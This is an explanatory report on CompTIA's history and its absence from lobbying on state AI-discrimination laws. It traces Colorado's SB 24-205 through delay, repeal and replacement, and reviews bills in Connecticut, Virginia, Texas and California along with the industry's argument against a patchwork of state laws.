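# CompTIA's lobbying on state and federal AI legislation

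## What CompTIA is and how it lobbied

The Computing Technology Industry Association (CompTIA) was for four decades a US trade association for businesses that sell and service information technology. It also sold professional certifications such as A+, Network+ and Security+, which technicians earn by exam and show to employers. The nonprofit membership association did the lobbying and has since changed its name. A separate for-profit certification and training company, owned by private equity, kept the name CompTIA.

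CompTIA shut down its own lobbying operation in August 2020, almost four years before Colorado passed its May 2024 law on AI in high-stakes decisions. Any assessment of CompTIA's influence on state AI bills has to account for that gap.

### From computer dealers to a lobbying arm

CompTIA began in 1982 as the Association of Better Computer Dealers and was renamed the Computing Technology Industry Association in 1990. Its policy work mainly represented small and medium technology firms. When it set out to change that in 2014, Federal News Network observed that public-sector lobbying had not been its focus.

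In May 2014, CompTIA bought TechAmerica, a well-known trade group that represented large technology companies. TechAmerica was formed by a merger in 2009, but one of its predecessors dated from 1943, when David Packard and 25 of Hewlett-Packard's suppliers founded an association of West Coast electronics makers. TechAmerica was in trouble before the sale. Four of its lobbyists had left together for a rival, the Information Technology Industry Council, in November 2013, and TechAmerica had sued. Federal News Network described an almost complete turnover in TechAmerica's public-sector staff.

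The merged organization kept CompTIA's name, leadership and board but at first used the TechAmerica brand for advocacy, InformationWeek reported in *Tech Advocacy Groups CompTIA, TechAmerica Merge*. It later dropped that brand and lobbied at every level of government as CompTIA, according to SMB Nation's *CompTIA Advocates under Unified Brand*.

CompTIA's State Government Affairs team dealt with legislatures and governors. In *States Gear Up for 2018 Sessions*, it pitched membership largely on cost, arguing that small firms have little money for policy work and that an association active in all 50 states can do it for them. The team negotiated over taxes, environmental rules, education and procurement, and tried to shape bills on new technologies before they passed. Alexi Madon ran it as vice president. In March 2020 CompTIA hired Laura Curtis, a former policy advocate for the California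 Chamber of Commerce, to cover California and Hawaii and to handle state tax policy nationwide. Cinnamon Rogers, appointed in 2019, led federal, state and international advocacy (CompTIA, 2019).

CompTIA's *Champion the Tech Entrepreneur* lists all of the team's priorities for 2018, and AI is not among them. The list does show how the association approached technologies that legislators had only begun to notice. CompTIA wanted "sensible definitions" for biometrics, geolocation and blockchain, and planned to resist over-regulation of drones. On energy use and recycling, it preferred voluntary programs to mandates. The last known list in this series is CompTIA's *2020 State Government Affairs Policy Priorities*, from January 2020.

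The association lobbied in Washington as CompTIA Member Services, LLC. ProPublica's *Lobbying by CompTIA Member Services, LLC* draws on federal disclosures that list bills on taxes for digital goods, data breaches, patent lawsuits and 5G security, as well as two training bills, the CHANCE in TECH Act and the Cyber Ready Workforce Act. The disclosures run to 2020 and include no AI bill. ProPublica's listing gives no dollar amounts, and no figure has been found for what State Government Affairs spent in any state.

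### Lobbying stops in 2020

CompTIA's retreat from lobbying began with right-to-repair bills, which would make manufacturers give owners and independent technicians the parts and manuals they need to fix products. CompTIA had opposed one in Nebraska in 2017, which was awkward because it certified repair technicians. On February 3, 2020, it "permanently stepped back" from all lobbying on the subject (CompTIA, 2020).

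Six months later, CompTIA told members in an email that it was "ceasing all state and federal lobbying activities" for its public policy members, as Business of Tech quoted in *CompTIA ends their state and federal lobbying efforts* (2020). It would put the resources into diversity and equal opportunity in the technology workforce, but keep "an outsourced capacity" for major laws and regulations affecting its core members, the managed service providers (MSPs), which run other businesses' computer systems for a fee.

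Business of Tech is the only outlet known to have reported the email, but the other evidence is consistent with it. The last coalition letter CompTIA is known to have joined, which sought longer exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods, is dated July 29, 2020 (CompTIA, 2020). In December 2022 an outside firm, Brumidi Group, registered to lobby the federal government for CompTIA, Inc., which would fit the description "outsourced capacity". Brumidi Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2022) lists only trade and cybersecurity as subjects. One of the two lobbyists it names, Charles Cooper, a former chief of staff to Representative Adam Putnam, also appears in ProPublica's listing for the earlier years, so CompTIA seems to have gone back to someone it knew.

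The state lobbyists' later jobs are mostly undocumented. Kelly Hitt, who had covered the western states for more than eight years, appears in an undated staff profile, *Kelly Hitt*, from the lobbying firm Platinum Advisors. Curtis took over her last territory, California and Hawaii, in March 2020, so Hitt had probably left before the shutdown.

### The sale of the name

On November 4, 2024, two private equity firms, H.I.G. Capital and Thoma Bravo, announced an agreement to buy the CompTIA brand and its certification and training business. CompTIA would become a for-profit company, and the existing nonprofit would separate from it (H.I.G. Capital, 2024). "The association itself is not being sold," said Todd Thibodeaux, then the chief executive, in CompTIA's *Sale of certification business allows greater focus on IT channel membership* (2024). The "IT channel" consists of the resellers, distributors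 and managed service providers (MSPs) that connect technology makers with the businesses that use their products.

The association kept its board, member communities, events and program for sharing information about cyber threats, along with the proceeds of the sale. Income from an endowment would replace the exam and training revenue that had supported its budget. ITPro's *GTIA charts new course with bold funding model and renewed purpose* puts the business's revenue at $250 million. Ehart (2025), in *Sale of CompTIA brand creates big endowment for GTIA*, reports that the sale was completed in early 2025 and that the price remains undisclosed. The exact closing day is not known.

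On January 9, 2025, the association announced its new name, the Global Technology Industry Association. GTIA (2025) said the change resulted from the sale and promised members the same mission. Its chief community officer, MJ Shoer, explained in MSP Success' *New Name, Same Mission* (2025) that GTIA may not create a technical certification for individuals that would compete with Network+ or Security+, and that the company may not teach people how to run an MSP or award a cybersecurity trustmark to a whole firm. By February 2026, GTIA counted more than 2,400 member companies.

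Neither side mentioned lobbying when it described what each would get. The in-house lobbying team had been gone for four years, so there was little to divide.

No known document names a person who lobbies under the CompTIA name in 2026. The latest registration found is Brumidi Group's, and it is unclear whether that work continues. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) describes CompTIA as lobbying on cybersecurity and data privacy, but the entry appears outdated because it lists Thibodeaux as chief executive, a year after MSP Success called him the former chief executive.

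### Two groups that are not CompTIA

CompTIA is easy to confuse with CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a separate trade group that is very active on AI. In January 2026, CCIA announced that it would testify against SB 6284, a Washington State bill on AI systems, because it considered the bill's requirements too broad and its standards too vague (CCIA, 2026).

Confusion with CTIA, the wireless industry's association, is a worse problem because a widely used database combines it with CompTIA. CalMatters' *California Computing Technology Industry Association*, an entry in the news organization's tracker of the California legislature, lists CompTIA, TechAmerica and CTIA as one organization that opposed AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems. That listing isn't evidence of CompTIA's position on the bill. The neighboring rows concern metal theft and telecommunications,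 which matter to wireless companies, and the testimony continues into April 2026, long after CompTIA's lobbying team had closed.

### What lobbying leaves on the record

A trade association has several ways to influence a bill, and they differ a great deal in how much an outsider can check afterwards.

Testimony is the easiest form of lobbying to trace because committees hear it in public. CalMatters' *Computer Technology Industry Association*, a separate, cleaner entry, shows CompTIA testifying in April 2017 on bills about gender pay gaps, secrecy agreements and career education. It also collects written positions that groups send to committees. CompTIA opposed SB 1001, a 2018 bill on the disclosure of bots, and supported a state working group on blockchain. The tracker has no data for 2019 through 2022, so it misses the last year and a half of the association's lobbying.

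Written comments become public when a legislature posts them. Colorado, for example, posted a letter about the state's AI bill, SB 205, that BSA (2024), a trade group for business software makers, sent to a committee chair. Such letters are the best evidence an outsider can get because they usually give reasons and often propose wording.

Coalition letters are weaker evidence because a signature shows that a group accepted the text, but not who wrote it or how hard anyone pushed for it. CompTIA (2020) signed one that June, two months before it stopped lobbying, asking Congress to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) begin a framework for managing AI risk. Veto requests come later, when a legislature has passed a bill and only the governor can stop it. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* publicized one against SB 1047, a California bill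 on the safety of the largest AI models. There is no known evidence that CompTIA was part of that coalition.

Private meetings are the least documented form of lobbying. Lobbyists have to register, and the State of Wisconsin's *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* page, for example, has fields for the group's lobbyists and lists bills it lobbied on. But the register doesn't show what a lobbyist told a legislator or what the legislator then changed. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reports that Google took no official position against a California privacy bill while it organized the opposition behind the scenes. The company had disclosed nearly $700,000 of state lobbying that year, on that bill and others, but no one could have learned from the sum alone which side it was on.

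Legislatures also give industry a formal role by statute, through seats on task forces. In *An Emergent Focus on Discrimination in Automated Decision Systems*, written for the consumer advocacy group Consumer Reports, Rubenstein (2024) reviewed state AI bills from 2024 as they stood on September 5 and found 35 that proposed a task force or study. Eight became law, and together they created 129 positions.

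| Seats in the eight laws | Number | Share of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry representatives | 22 | 17% |
| Public-interest groups, including organized labor | 13 | 10% |
| Consumer representatives | 2 | 2% |

Rubenstein left academics and government officials out of both the industry and the public-interest totals. He also left out "expert" seats unless the law made clear which side the expert would come from, so the true industry share could be higher. The count covers only the seats that legislators reserved on advisory bodies, though it is sometimes mistaken for a tally of who supported or opposed AI bills. It does not mention CompTIA.

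### The usual state AI bill

Most of the relevant bills share a design. Suppose a software firm builds a program that reads résumés, scores each applicant and recommends whom to interview, and a hospital chain licenses it to fill nursing jobs. The software firm is the developer, and the hospital chain is the deployer because it uses the program to make decisions about people. Hiring is a consequential decision, a term that also covers decisions about housing, credit, insurance, schooling and health care. If the score is a substantial factor in who gets the job, the program is a high-risk AI system.

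These bills aim to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unjustified different treatment of a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. For example, the résumé program might have learned from past hires to mark down people with a gap in their work history, and so reject more mothers than fathers, even if nobody at either firm intended it.

A typical bill would require the developer to tell the hospital chain what the program is for, what kind of data went into it and what risks of bias the developer knows about. The hospital chain would have to tell applicants that an AI system is helping to judge them. It would also have to write an impact assessment, a review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. Some bills, such as Washington's SB 6284, go further and include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations instead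 of waiting for the state to act.

Rubenstein found 20 bills on bias in automated decisions across 12 states in 2024, three of them solely about employment. Two became law: Colorado's SB 205, which puts duties on both developers and deployers, and Illinois's HB 3773, which covers only employment discrimination. TechNet, another technology trade group, worked on 761 bills on all subjects in 45 states in 2024 and tracked 2,240 more, and 465 of the total dealt with AI. Keeping up with that many bills takes a standing team in the states, which CompTIA no longer had.

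Its members still had a stake in the outcome. A software vendor would usually be a developer, and almost any employer could be a deployer. An MSP that sets up the résumé program for the hospital chain could be a developer, a deployer or neither, depending on a bill's wording and on how much the MSP alters the software. A firm with clients in several states might be classified differently in each, which is the industry's main complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws.

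## The argument against a patchwork of state laws, and Colorado's AI Act

CompTIA argued against a patchwork of state privacy laws in 2019 and 2020, while it still had lobbyists. No known CompTIA document applies that argument to a state bill on AI decisions. The privacy papers are still the best guide to its reasoning, and other trade groups later made nearly the same argument about AI.

### The argument in CompTIA's words

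In July 2019, CompTIA (2019) announced a panel discussion on Capitol Hill and counted more than 240 privacy bills in state legislatures, in addition to new privacy laws in California and Europe. It said these bills and laws pointed to "the need for a comprehensive federal solution to online privacy."

Its fullest statement came that October, in comments on a voluntary privacy framework that NIST was drafting. CompTIA (2019) argued that new privacy laws were more likely to bring "significant compliance costs and stifled innovation" than better protection for consumers. It said that large companies were already spending billions of dollars to comply and that some smaller ones were considering withdrawing services from places with strict laws, but it gave no source for either claim. It wanted one federal law based on risk. It liked NIST's framework because each firm could fit it to its own business,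 but it did not want the framework written into law.

At a CompTIA event in February 2020, Scott Crespo called state-by-state compliance increasingly "untenable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *To Comply with State Privacy Laws, Companies Ironically Need More Data* (2020). Crespo ran a firm that helps companies comply with privacy laws, so he had both experience with the problem and a financial interest in it.

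CompTIA had other objections to state bills, and the patchwork was not always its main one. CompTIA's *Vote NO on HB 2866*, a flyer against a 2019 Oregon privacy bill, doesn't mention other states' laws. It attacks the bill's definitions, under which a shopper might have to give consent in ten stores on one trip to the mall, and a shop would need a burglar's consent to film him. It also objects to a "costly system of enforcement" through private lawsuits. The flyer praises Oregon's earlier privacy laws, so CompTIA could accept state legislation when industry had helped to write it.

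### Does it hold for AI?

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is that their differing definitions and duties cost firms money, with small firms paying the most relative to their size, so states should wait for a common standard or copy one.

Trade groups usually support the claim that state laws differ by counting bills. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 AI bills were under consideration in June 2026, after 150 became law in 2025. But most of them have little to do with the software vendor and the hospital chain in the earlier example. S&P Global reported that of the roughly 1,370 bills states had introduced by July 10, 2025, many dealt with sexual images made by AI, and others with a single industry or with government's own use of the technology. Rubenstein counted only two new laws on bias in automated decisions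 in 2024, Colorado's and Illinois's, though the two did differ.

The evidence on cost is weaker. TechNet has cited an estimate that California's privacy law would cost businesses between $467 million and about $16.5 billion over ten years, a 35-fold range that depends on how many businesses had to comply. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, put the cost of a Connecticut AI bill at about $224 million, but it is not known how the group calculated the figure, so it deserves little weight.

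Even a good estimate of this kind would give only the cost of one state's law, while the patchwork argument is about the cost of having several. To measure that, an economist would have to work out how much a second state's law adds for a firm that already complies with Colorado's. The added cost could be close to zero if the second state accepts the same paperwork.

In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll, 65% of small businesses were worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points from 2024, CIO Dive reported. The poll measured concern rather than spending and didn't separate AI from privacy. In October 2026, Crenshaw (2026) complained on the Chamber's behalf, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its latest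 AI rules would cost.

Elsewhere, Crenshaw has argued that the most restrictive state's law effectively binds any business that operates nationwide. This may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the patchwork argument. A firm that follows the strictest law everywhere runs one compliance program rather than fifty, so its real objection is to strictness. The two complaints are consistent only where no single law is the strictest, for example if one state requires yearly impact assessments and another requires a written explanation for each rejected applicant.

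The claim about small firms is the most plausible of the four. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a lawyer charges about the same to read a statute for a firm of ten people as for a firm of ten thousand. ACT (2025), a trade group for app developers, warned that a patchwork of AI laws would impose "heavy costs on small businesses". But a small firm with customers in only one state doesn't have to deal with the patchwork. The claim applies better to firms that work in several states without a legal department, such as an MSP with clients in five states. Legislators can also scale the duties to the firm. Under Colorado's 2024 law, for instance, how elaborate a deployer's risk program had to be depended partly on the deployer's size and complexity.

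Other trade groups advised states to follow an existing framework or to wait. In *Striking the Balance*, the Software & Information Industry Association asked states to follow NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The Consumer Technology Association, a separate group from CompTIA, asked Connecticut to see how AI laws in California and New York performed "before adding another state layer".

Supporters of state laws answer that states would be waiting indefinitely for a federal law. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* explains that states are legislating because Congress hasn't. CompTIA already called the need for a federal privacy law "immediate" in 2019. In June 2026, Congress was only beginning to debate a law on the most advanced AI models, which is a different subject from hiring software.

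They also point out that states copy one another, and Colorado is the best example. Its sponsors wrote SB 24-205 alongside Connecticut's SB 2, and amendments adopted in Connecticut appeared in Colorado's bill a week or two later. In a joint letter to Colorado's governor, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), sixteen organizations called this a "valiant attempt" to avoid a patchwork but complained that it had made the process confusing. Their other objections, to the new risks for business and the attorney general's broad power to make rules, would have applied equally if all fifty states had passed the same text.

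The last reply concerns harms that people cannot see. The sixteen organizations argued that existing laws against discrimination already protect Coloradans, whatever technology a business uses. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), Connecticut's economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, took a similar view and feared that companies would leave the state rather than comply. Tanya Hughes, the head of Connecticut's human rights commission, disagreed. She told the same committee that AI systems learn from data shaped by past discrimination and can carry the bias forward without anyone intending it.

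Existing law forbids the hospital chain to reject women because they are women. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can complain about it, and she may not know that a program scored her. Notice and explanation requirements address this problem in a way that a general ban on discrimination doesn't. This gap is the strongest reason for a new law, though it supports disclosure more clearly than it supports Colorado's other requirements.

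### What Colorado's 2024 law required

SB 24-205 would have required both the firm that built the résumé program and the hospital chain using it to take reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The firm would also have had to give the chain the usual disclosures, explain how it had tested the program for bias and how the program should be used, and post a summary statement on its website. If it learned that the program had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew to be using the program.

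The hospital chain would have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment, and it would have had to renew the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the software. It would also have had to notify applicants and give those it rejected the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and a way to appeal.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so applicants could not sue under it. A firm that followed the law and the attorney general's rules was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

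### Passage and the search for a delay

Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored the bill, which went through the legislature in less than four weeks. As the bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto his state's SB 2. Rodriguez went ahead alone, although the administration of Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, wanted to turn the bill into a task force, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill might have too few guardrails.

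A patchwork of state laws can result as easily from a veto as from a new law. Colorado became the outlier because another state's governor vetoed a matching bill.

On May 7, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Polis to veto the bill, arguing that nobody had first studied where existing law fell short. Chamber of Progress (2024) complained to him on May 10 about the bill's extensive disclosure requirements. Polis signed the bill on May 17. He told reporters that the effective date, February 1, 2026, left "ample time for any improvements" (The Colorado Sun, 2024), but he also sent legislators a letter about his reservations. According to Chamberlin's *Colorado Legislature Fails to Delay Implementation of AI Law*, one of them was that the law could complicate a patchwork of compliance obligations.

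A state task force considered the improvements. The most detailed industry proposal, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*, is a line-by-line draft dated December 20, 2024, from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

| Subject | The law as enacted | What the three groups proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact | A violation of existing anti-discrimination law |
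| Risks a developer must guard against | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known only |
| Discovered discrimination | Developer reports it to the attorney general within 90 days | Developer hands over documents if the attorney general has cause and asks |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, and after each substantial change | Only after a substantial change, and at most once a year |
| NIST's AI risk framework | One factor in judging a deployer's program | Following it counts as compliance |
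| Developer's documents written for another law | No provision | Accepted if reasonably similar |

Only the proposals in the last two rows address the patchwork. They would let a firm use one set of documents, or one recognized framework, in several states without any action by Congress. The other four would reduce the law's burden even on a firm that had never done business outside Colorado. The draft also proposed exemptions for data security systems and tools that optimize infrastructure, the kind of software that MSPs run for their clients.

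A bill to amend the law and an attempt to postpone it both failed in May 2025. On May 19, CTA (2025) thanked Polis for trying to delay the law and asked him to seek another vote in a special session. Before that session met in August, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a letter to the governor and legislature, asked for a pause and "targeted improvements". It cited the task force's finding that several areas of the law, including definitions, needed clarification.

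This time the legislature agreed. SB25B-004 moved only the law's starting date, from February 1 to the end of June 2026. CCIA (2025) wrote to Polis in support on August 28, saying the extra months would allow a more thoughtful solution.

### Repeal and replacement in 2026

The 2024 law never took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the AI company xAI sued to challenge it in April 2026, and on May 14 the state repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement has been suspended since the suit. How the suspension affects the new law is unclear, because xAI's complaint was about the old one.

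SB 26-189 drops the term "high-risk AI system" and regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data to produce an output that makes, guides or assists a decision about someone. The bill applies when the output materially influences a consequential decision. The résumé program would still be covered, since scoring and ranking people count as influence.

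Developers must still tell deployers about a product's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Deployers must notify people before using the technology on them and explain any adverse decision in plain language within 30 days. The person affected can ask for a correction of wrong data and a "meaningful human review". *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes these requirements but mentions neither a general duty of care nor yearly impact assessments.

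Liability for bias now falls under the state's existing anti-discrimination law, and developers and deployers are each liable according to their share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as intended. That is close to what the three business groups wanted in 2024. The attorney general remains the only enforcer, and until 2030 the office must give firms 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

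PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world results. That seems fair from the perspective of a rejected job applicant, since the new law keeps the parts she would see: the notice, the reasons and the review. Businesses mostly gained relief from duties that applied before anyone had been harmed.

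The dispute has since moved to the attorney general's rules. His office published a first draft on August 11 and asked how much an AI system's output must influence a decision before the law applies, offering a low and a high threshold as options. It published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups asked for changes and more time to comply.

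The attorney general kept the January 1 date but said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw replied that a statement of policy doesn't bind anyone, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Chamber has a reasonable argument for this gap, since it expected the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. The October hearing is the latest known step.

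### CompTIA's part in Colorado

No known document shows CompTIA asking Colorado's legislature, governor or task force for anything on SB 24-205 or the law that replaced it. CompTIA did not sign the joint letter of May 24, 2024, which lists eleven earlier letters, testimonies and news reports on the bill. None of the listed letters or testimonies came from CompTIA. It also was not one of the three groups behind the December proposals.

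Others were responsible for the delay. Polis sought it, CTA and the TechFreedom letter asked for it, CCIA supported it, and the legislature voted for it.

This is unsurprising, since CompTIA had closed its lobbying operation in 2020. Business of Tech wrote at the time that the withdrawal left "a space for another player" to speak for technology service providers. No group clearly filled that space in Colorado, where the sixteen signatories included hospitals, advertisers, payment companies and app developers, but no group devoted to MSPs.

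CompTIA's silence doesn't prove that it did nothing. It kept some outside lobbying capacity and could still write to lawmakers. In June 2022, it sent a House committee a letter supporting the annual defense bill and drawing attention to a proposal on AI in national security (CompTIA, 2022).

Without a CompTIA request to compare with the Colorado laws, the closest substitute is what it had said about privacy. It opposed private lawsuits, and neither Colorado law allows them. It also favored NIST's voluntary approach, and said in 2019 that NIST's privacy framework should not be written into law. Colorado's 2024 law refers to NIST's AI framework, but as a standard for a mandatory program. The laws only partly match CompTIA's positions, and the match doesn't show whether CompTIA influenced them, because TechNet and its partners were asking for similar things in Denver at the time.

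## Bills in Connecticut, Virginia, Texas and California

As in Colorado, there is no known testimony, letter or comment from CompTIA on any AI bill or rule in these four states. The best evidence comes from California, where two committees printed lists of positions on AB 2930 in 2024, and Connecticut, where a committee summarized its 2025 and 2026 hearings. CompTIA appears in none of these documents. They don't cover Connecticut's hearing of February 29, 2024, or anything in Virginia and Texas, but by then CompTIA's lobbyists had been gone for more than three years.

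CompTIA's nearest known positions are older. It opposed California's bot disclosure bill in 2018. In March 2019 it opposed bills in several states that would have made government contractors run tracking software on larger contracts, warning of "massive privacy and security vulnerabilities" (CompTIA, 2019). That objection was to the state ordering firms to install a product, so it applies poorly to bills that require firms to examine products they have already chosen.

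Other people argued for and against the AI bills. In Connecticut, they included owners of small technology firms, the kind of business CompTIA used to represent.

### Connecticut

Connecticut State Senator James Maroney tried three years in a row to regulate AI. His SB 2 of 2024 contained the same duty of reasonable care for developers as Colorado's law, and Connecticut Public (2024) reported that SB 2's duty would start in July 2025. The bill, published as the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined discrimination broadly. The definition covered any use of a system that "materially increases the risk" of unjustified treatment or impact, so a résumé-screening program could have met it without having rejected anyone.

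The bill drew on a state working group whose members had not agreed on everything. It contained many but not all of the group's consensus items, according to *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) from the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA). CCIA (2024) sent the committee its concerns for the February hearing. The committee then amended the bill and approved it unanimously, according to CBIA's *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024).

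The agreement did not last. The Senate amended the bill on April 17 and again on April 24, the day it passed (Plural Policy, 2024). The vote was 24 to 12, with Democrats in favor and Republicans opposed, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). The technology industry was also split. Microsoft and IBM favored the bill, while the Consumer Technology Association, most of whose members are small or mid-sized, opposed it. One would expect roughly this division if compliance costs weigh most on small firms.

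The bill stalled in the House after Governor Lamont threatened a veto. AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), the joint letter about Colorado's law, quotes an interview in which Lamont said that "you shouldn't have one state doing it" and that states should act together.

Maroney's second SB 2, in 2025, covered automated decisions on jobs, schooling, housing, insurance, health care and government services. Companies would have had to assess their systems for the risk of unfair decisions, keep a plan for reducing that risk and disclose how they had tested them. A company that reported a problem and promptly fixed it would have avoided a penalty. The Connecticut General Assembly's summary of the February 2025 hearing records the arguments in unusual detail.

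Small technology firms took different positions on the bill. Rock Vitale, whose company helps businesses adopt AI, supported it but wanted small businesses exempted. Matthew Wallace, who runs VRSim, a small maker of virtual reality training, had looked at what testing would cost his company and thought the bill kept that cost down by requiring tests only for bias. His operations manager, David Zboray, argued that without rules friendly to smaller companies, a few very large ones would take over the market. CBIA, on the other side, asked for a small-business exemption because of the added cost. Three witnesses from two firms are too few to represent small technology companies, but their testimony is a reason not to assume that CompTIA's members would all have opposed such a bill.

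Exempting small employers also has a drawback, because they can use the same résumé-screening program as a hospital chain, and the applicants they reject lose just as much.

Some objections concerned what developers and users can know about a system. Workday, which sells personnel software, supported the bill's general framework but objected to a requirement that developers disclose the results of customers' ongoing testing. It said developers often can't see customer data once a system is in use. The American Staffing Association, whose members use such software, said staffing agencies shouldn't have to write impact assessments because they have "little or no insight" into how their tools were developed.

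Both complaints are believable. Together they are a good reason to require developers and deployers to share information, since the developer knows how it built the program and the deployer knows whom the program is rejecting. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, supported the bill partly because it would make both developers and deployers disclose more.

The staffing association also said it was impossible to notify everyone whose résumé a program had screened, and asked that a pop-up on a website count as notice. A pop-up would reach people who apply through the site, but not those whose résumés the agency found elsewhere. Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy & Technology instead wanted applicants to get more detailed notice before the decision, when they could still act on it.

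Chamber of Progress argued that nobody can determine whether a tool or a person caused a discriminatory outcome. This is a difficulty for courts, but also a reason to keep records of what the tool recommended. The ACLU's Connecticut branch thought the bill's record-keeping was too weak because a company would have to complete an impact assessment but would not have to correct the discrimination it found.

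Witnesses disagreed about whether the bill had been expanded or scaled back. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called it "significantly more expansive" than the version the Senate had passed in 2024. The Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information said the bill weakened consumer protections and complained that companies would have to disclose risks only if 1,000 or more customers were affected. Both could be right, because a bill can cover more technology while requiring less of each company.

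The bill failed under another veto threat. The Hartford Business Journal reports that some money for AI education did pass, including $500,000 for an online AI academy at Charter Oak State College and $1.5 million over two years for computing power for colleges and small businesses. Almost everyone liked the bill's training provisions, and Chamber of Progress supported them even while opposing the rest.

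SB 5, which passed in 2026, had narrower rules on automated decisions but was broader in other areas. In the version that left committee that March, the decision rules covered only employment. Employers would have to disclose when a program was a substantial factor in hiring, firing or discipline, and people could see and correct data about them that came from third parties. The Connecticut General Assembly's summary compares this to the right to dispute a credit report. The bill also made testing for bias a defense against a discrimination claim. Other parts dealt with companion chatbots, labels for synthetic content and whistleblowers at the largest AI developers.

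Vitale called the focus on employment a "smart, focused approach." Daniel O'Keefe, the economic development commissioner who had argued against regulation in 2025, backed the training and planning provisions. The committee's summary records no objection from him to the employment rules.

Business groups still objected. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, said the bill added to an "unsustainable patchwork", and CCIA said its anti-discrimination provisions duplicated existing law. The state's bankers pointed to a memo from Attorney General William Tong confirming that existing anti-discrimination law applies to AI. But the memo doesn't provide the new defense that SB 5 offers employers that test their software.

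Unions thought the bill too lenient. Several wanted workers to be able to sue, and the state AFL-CIO wanted impact assessments before an employer used any such program.

### Virginia

HB 2094 would have imposed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. On February 19, 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto it. The Chamber said it shared the bill's ethical goals, but it argued that nobody had properly studied how the liability and impact assessment requirements would affect smaller businesses or whether they conflicted with existing Virginia law.

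Youngkin vetoed the bill in March. He said it would "turn back the clock on Virginia's economic growth" and stifle the AI industry, and that many existing laws already protected consumers. Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, quoted these reasons to a Texas committee on March 26.

The Chamber made the same point about existing law in its letter, but so did many other business groups, so the match can't show who persuaded him. The prediction about growth is harder to reconcile with the letter. If nobody had studied the bill's effects on business, as the Chamber complained, it was too early to be sure they would be so bad.

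The Future of Privacy Forum did not treat Virginia's approach as extreme. A week after the Chamber wrote to Youngkin, the Forum advised Connecticut to make its bill more targeted by borrowing from both Colorado's and Virginia's legislation.

### Texas

Texas went furthest in narrowing a bill. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced HB 1709 just before Christmas 2024. It would have banned some uses of AI and placed heavy obligations on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to Fortune (2025). The bill never got out of committee.

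In March 2025 Capriglione introduced HB 149 instead. *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, calls it a "heavily watered-down version." Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (2025).

HB 1709 would have required a hospital chain, for example, to write an impact assessment for its résumé program. HB 149 dropped that requirement for private businesses.

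The treatment of discrimination changed even more. Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 1709) defined algorithmic discrimination as a "condition", so it covered discriminatory results whether or not anyone intended them. HB 149 forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse outcome for one group is not enough on its own to prove intent. A résumé program that had learned to mark down mothers would clearly have been covered by HB 1709, but it probably falls outside HB 149 unless someone wanted that result.

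The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of HB 149 says witnesses had warned that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistakes. The law's ban on intentional discrimination does little about inadvertent bias, which was one of the reasons given for the law. The best defense of HB 149 is that other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and that a business can obey a ban on intentional wrongdoing without hiring anyone to write reports.

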